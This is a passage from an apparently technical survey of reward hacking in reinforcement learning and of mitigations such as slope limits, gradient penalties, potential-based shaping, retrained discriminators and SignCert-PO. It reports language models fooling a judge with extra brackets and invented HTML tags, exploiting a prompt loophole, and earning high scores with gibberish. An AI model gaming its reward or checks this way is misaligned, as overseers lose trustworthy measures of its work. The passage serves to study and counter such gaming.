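Related methods adapt the discriminator in other ways. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), Ye, Dong and colleagues trained a student model with 14 billion parameters to imitate the answers of a stronger teacher, GPT-5-Chat. Their method starts with a warm-up in which, according to *SODA* (2026), the student gets one pass of supervised training while the discriminator learns from pairs of answers to prefer the teacher's. The student became comparable to GPT-5-Chat in an automatic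 evaluation of chat answers. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to compare an expert's answer with the model's, and its method nearly matched a verifier on Countdown. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) limits the discriminator to fixed features chosen by the designer and regularly refits it to the model's recent answers.

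## How capacity and smoothing change reward hacking

Giving every behaviour the same reward prevents reward hacking, but then the agent learns nothing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a proof that a non-constant reward is completely safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Learned rewards almost never meet that condition, so any reward an agent can learn from is likely to be exploitable to some degree.

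The policy gradient shows how learning and hacking are connected. Write the learned reward as r = r* + u, where r* is the true reward and u is the classifier's error. The gradient is the covariance between the reward and the score function g, and covariances add, so

∇J = Cov(r*, g) + Cov(u, g).

The first term improves the agent's real performance, and the second leads it to exploit errors. The agent receives only their sum. Multiplying the reward by a constant scales both terms by the same factor, but smoothing the classifier or changing its capacity can affect one more than the other. RM-Gemma-2B was the inaccurate reward model with the highest variance, and much of that variance probably came from u.

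### What a slope limit prevents

If a reward has a Lipschitz constant of k, an agent that changes its behaviour by a distance e can gain at most k × e. Suppose a robot tilts its gripper by 0.01 units, which hides a badly seated cable from the camera. With k = 1, the tilt can raise the reward by at most 0.01, whereas with an unrestricted classifier it could raise the reward from 0.01 to 0.99.

A false peak, meaning a high reward for behaviour that doesn't deserve it, therefore can't be both tall and narrow. The steepest slope of a bell-shaped peak is 0.61 times its height divided by its width. With k = 1, a peak of width 0.01 can be at most 0.016 high.

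A slope limit still allows tall false peaks if they are wide, and an agent finds wide peaks more easily. Suppose a policy draws actions from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and there is a false peak of height 1 at −2. A peak of width 0.01 adds −0.003 to the policy gradient, while one of width 1 adds −0.26, about 100 times as much. The wider peak's steepest slope is only 0.61. When mislabelled training examples support a false peak, a slope limit may widen the peak instead of flattening it, drawing the agent towards it.

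A smooth reward also gives credit to failures that resemble successes. If the reward can change by at most k per unit of distance and a success scores 1, any behaviour at a distance d from that success must score at least 1 − kd. With k = 1, a cable that stops 0.1 units short of its socket gets at least 0.9, although it isn't connected.

A smooth classifier can continue a trend far from the training data. In the earlier example, the logit rose in a straight line from the agent's speed of 0 to the expert's speed of 5. Nothing in the data prevents that line from continuing to a speed of 10, where the agent would earn more than the expert. That line stays within the slope limit everywhere, so smoothing doesn't correct this error.

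### Errors from too little and too much capacity

A classifier with too little capacity gives the same reward to behaviours that it can't tell apart, as the linear discriminator did in the obstacle example. If the designer also rewards the agent for saving energy or time, a bad behaviour that saves even a little of either can then earn more total reward than the good one. Retraining the classifier doesn't help, because it can't represent the difference between the two behaviours.

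A classifier with too much capacity makes more erratic errors. According to Stanford's course notes, it can become overconfident about visual artefacts, which creates reward spikes for the agent to exploit. These errors depend partly on the training sample and the random starting weights, so a designer can look for them by training several classifiers and comparing their scores, but this doesn't reveal errors that all the classifiers share. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which agents still exploited a misleading feature when every reward model in a group favoured it.

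### Favouring flat maxima in language models

A slope limit is difficult to apply to a language model's reward because the distance between two written answers is hard to define. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the length of the policy gradient. The penalty favours flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's parameters hardly affect its reward.

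Their argument assumes that the slope of the true reward never exceeds L. If two answers lie within a distance δ of each other but their learned rewards differ by more than K, and K is larger than Lδ, the learned reward must exaggerate the difference. Let P be the probability that two answers sampled from the policy form such a pair. Compared with the true reward, the learned reward's loss on human preferences is then higher by at least

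2 × (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P,

where σ is the sigmoid. With K = 2, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 0.1, the extra loss is at least 0.013. The theory linking flat maxima to a low P covers only continuous actions, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments.

In one experiment, small language models answered school mathematics questions, and another small model judged their answers against the correct solution. Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. Its accuracy rose instead to 55.5 per cent with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, and to 67.8 per cent with the gradient penalty. When a rule-based checker replaced the judge, the gradient penalty helped much less, raising accuracy from 72.9 to 75.7 per cent.

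If a policy always uses the same successful trick, its answers all earn the same reward. Its gradient is therefore small too, so the penalty doesn't discourage the trick. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat but wrong maxima, though they didn't see this happen.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt that let it earn reward without solving them. After one pass through the data, the true reward was 0.19 with ordinary training and 0.39 with the gradient penalty. After two passes, it was zero with both. A loophole that works on every problem probably creates a broad, flat maximum, which this penalty can't remove.

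Deng and colleagues got better results by restricting the direction of each update. They first trained the model briefly on clean solutions and recorded the main directions in which its parameters moved. During reinforcement learning, they kept only the part of each gradient that lay along those directions. The true reward was still between 0.51 and 0.53 after two passes. This preliminary study tested one model and one kind of loophole, and the method needs clean solutions.

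### Adding a slope without changing the best policy

A designer can reward progress without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 for a method called potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

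[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that if the attempt never ends and the potential is bounded, the term with s_T vanishes as well. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it doesn't control its starting state.

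Shaping removes the incentive to hover near success that arose in the earlier example, where hovering at D = 0.9 earned 90 and finishing earned 1. Keep the discount factor of 0.99, but let the reward be 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, and use D as the potential. If the agent starts at D = 0.1, moving to the hovering position earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.791. From there, it has two options:

- Each step of hovering earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009, which adds up to −0.9 if the agent hovers forever.
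- Finishing earns 1 for success and −0.9 from shaping, a total of 0.1.

Finishing is better by exactly 1, as it is without shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that going round in a loop can't raise the agent's total return, even though individual steps in the loop can earn positive shaping rewards.

The potential must be zero in every state that ends an episode, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. Otherwise a spacecraft that crashed beside its landing pad would keep the potential it had gained by getting close. A time limit can cause a similar problem. If the episode above stops after 100 steps while the agent is hovering, and the designer doesn't set the final potential to zero, the agent keeps a discounted potential of 0.99^100 × 0.9 ≈ 0.33.

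*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential of the starting states. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, which is the condition for a reward that can't be hacked. But that ranking comes from the original reward, so if the original success detector classifies failures as successes, shaping preserves the advantage of exploiting them.

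Shaping also helps learning less than one might expect from rewards given at every step. It lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so it changes neither the differences between actions nor the exact policy gradient. An agent that never succeeds and learns only from complete returns still can't tell which attempts were better. Shaping mainly helps agents whose critic learns one step at a time, because it has the same effect as starting the critic's estimates at Φ instead of zero. A good potential gives such a critic useful initial estimates, but a poor one can slow learning.

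A designer can therefore keep a strict success detector as the reward and use a smooth classifier only as the potential. Errors in the smooth classifier may mislead the agent for a while, but they don't change which policy is best.

### Frozen and retrained classifiers

A frozen classifier keeps its errors, so an agent that finds an error can exploit it for the rest of training. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can find meaningless text that leading reward models score highly.

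Retraining the classifier on the agent's outputs can correct such errors, as VICE does by labelling visited states as failures. However, a slope limit restricts this correction, especially when an exploit closely resembles a real success. If the two are 0.1 units apart and k = 1, the exploit's score can be at most 0.1 below the success's, however often the designer labels the exploit as a failure. Lowering it further would lower the success's score too.

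*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows hacking, but each round helps less than the one before.

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties as new problems appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model periodically reads the agent's outputs and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies these penalties to every new output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the frozen reward model alone kept raising the reward model's score, but results on external benchmarks eventually fell. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and gave better results. The benefit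 remained even after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found.

### A discriminator against repetitive music

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) combines a frozen reward with a discriminator that keeps training. The agent plays chords to accompany a live melody without access to the notes that come next. The frozen reward came from several models that score how well the chords fit the melody. Agents trained on it learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost any melody.

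The discriminator learned to separate the agent's chord sequences from those in a collection of pop and folk songs. The reward also included −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's output, with the same weight as the score for fit and the rule-based penalties for faults such as long silences. Repetitive chords could still score well for fit, but the discriminator could distinguish them from real music.

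Training had two phases:

1. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator trained once after every five policy updates.
2. After that, it trained only when its average reward over the last three policy updates exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to D of about 0.63.

Under the second rule, the discriminator stopped training until the agent had learned to earn a high score from it. Over 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator trained only 67 times, 27 of them in the second phase.

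In the table, harmony is the share of time steps at which the melody note belonged to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct patterns a set of sequences contains. The table gives results for melodies from the test set and from a separate collection that the agent had never trained on.

| System | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, new collection | Diversity, new collection |
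|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords, an earlier system | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| New method without discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| New method | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator brought diversity close to that of the original chords and slightly improved harmony. The version without it was repetitive despite a bonus for randomness and a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The gain in diversity was similar across three random seeds and larger with Dr. GRPO instead of PPO.

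Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems and, on average, rated the new method highest for harmony, speed of adaptation and their own sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for adaptation and control. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discriminator, because ReaLchords also used less training data and had no bonus for randomness.

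Doubling the discriminator's weight lowered harmony on the test set to 0.456 without raising diversity. Giving it the melody as well as the chords lowered harmony to 0.467 and diversity to 23.5, possibly because it memorised pairs from the training data. Without the rule-based penalties, the agent exploited the remaining rewards by producing invalid chord sequences, even with the discriminator in place.

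### Discounting answers whose advantage could change sign

Ono and colleagues reduce reward hacking without retraining the reward model. They examine the sign of each answer's advantage, which determines whether training makes the answer more or less probable. If a tiny change to the reward model would reverse the sign, the update could easily push the policy in the wrong direction.

The last layer of a typical reward model computes r = w·h + b, where h is a list of features of the answer and w is a list of weights. The advantage of answer j within its group is then w·(h_j − h̄), where h̄ is the average of the group's features. The smallest change to w that can bring this advantage to zero has length

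Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is the size of the error it allows for in w. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 1, but the first answer's features lie 2 units from the average and the second's lie 10 units away, so their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, their new advantages are 0.6 and −1. The method still reinforces the first answer but makes the second less probable, because a small error in w could explain its high reward.

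The designer sets ε indirectly, by choosing the share of answers in each batch whose advantages the method reverses. Ono and colleagues varied this share in a task of writing short summaries of Reddit posts. They used a stronger reward model in place of human judges, both to supply the preferences for training the weaker reward model and to compare the finished policy's summaries with human-written ones. The table gives the weaker model's average accuracy on the policy's outputs during training and the policy's final win rate, both in per cent.

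| Share of advantages reversed | Accuracy, Pythia 1B | Win rate, Pythia 1B | Accuracy, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Win rate, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.9 | 21.0 | 65.8 | 66.9 |
| 10% | 60.6 | 20.3 | 67.1 | 66.0 |
| 20% | 60.3 | 30.1 | 68.8 | 65.1 |
| 30% | 62.1 | 49.8 | 69.3 | 63.7 |
| 40% | 62.8 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 60.1 |
| 50% | 64.6 | 53.4 | 71.7 | 53.6 |

These results show a trade-off between making a reward hard to exploit and keeping it easy to learn from. Reversing more advantages generally kept the policy where the reward model was more accurate, but also removed useful information. For Pythia, whose reward model was barely better than chance under ordinary training, reversing 40 per cent worked best. For Qwen, whose reward model was more reliable, every share tested lowered the win rate.

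With the best share for each setting, SignCert-PO had the highest win rate of the methods tested in five of six combinations of task and model. Its advantage over ordinary training was usually smaller for larger models. Stopping early would also have achieved part of the gain for Pythia, since ordinary training reached a win rate of 55.8 per cent before it collapsed. SignCert-PO still needs a penalty for drifting from the starting model. When that penalty was very weak, the true reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

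A simpler version that used only the size of the advantage, ignoring how unusual the answer's features were, reached 54.3 per cent with Pythia. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving less weight to answers whose reward was close to the group's average.

Retraining the reward model on new outputs every 100,000 samples was almost as effective, raising the win rate of ordinary training to 57.6 per cent. Combining the two methods gave 62.3 per cent, though the researchers did only one run of each test that included retraining.

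### Reward-model size and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the learned reward keeps rising but the true reward stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023 by using a large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises evidence that larger learned reward models led to higher true rewards, while policy size made little difference. However, Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and in other work more capable agents often exploited faulty rewards more, so the small effect of policy size may not hold in general.

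Ono and colleagues also found that a reward model with 1 billion parameters lost accuracy faster during training than one with 2.8 billion. But each reward model was the same size as the policy it trained, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reward model size from that of policy size.

The amount of preference data limits the true reward too. Aouad and colleagues treat training as a choice among possible answers whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They proved that the average gain in true reward is at most

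σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data, p is the share of answers that suit a given prompt, and K is how far the policy may drift from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of n normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 log n) above the average. With p = 1, the data limit is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000. Using 500 times as much data therefore raises the limit by only 37 per cent. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further drift can't raise the limit, but it still gives the policy more opportunities to exploit errors.

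To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each model, they recorded the highest true reward they could reach by selecting or reweighting answers from a fixed language model. This peak grew in line with √(log M) for all three sizes, and the formula explained at least 97 per cent of the variation when the preference labels had no noise. The researchers didn't train a policy, so the experiments don't show whether reinforcement learning follows the same curve.

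As with the reward models that Razin and colleagues compared, a better judge isn't always a better source of reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) calls this mismatch the evaluator–rewarder gap. The study tested language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges of creative writing, and trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on their preferences. In matched comparisons, policies usually reached higher peak quality when the judge gave only a verdict than when it reasoned first.
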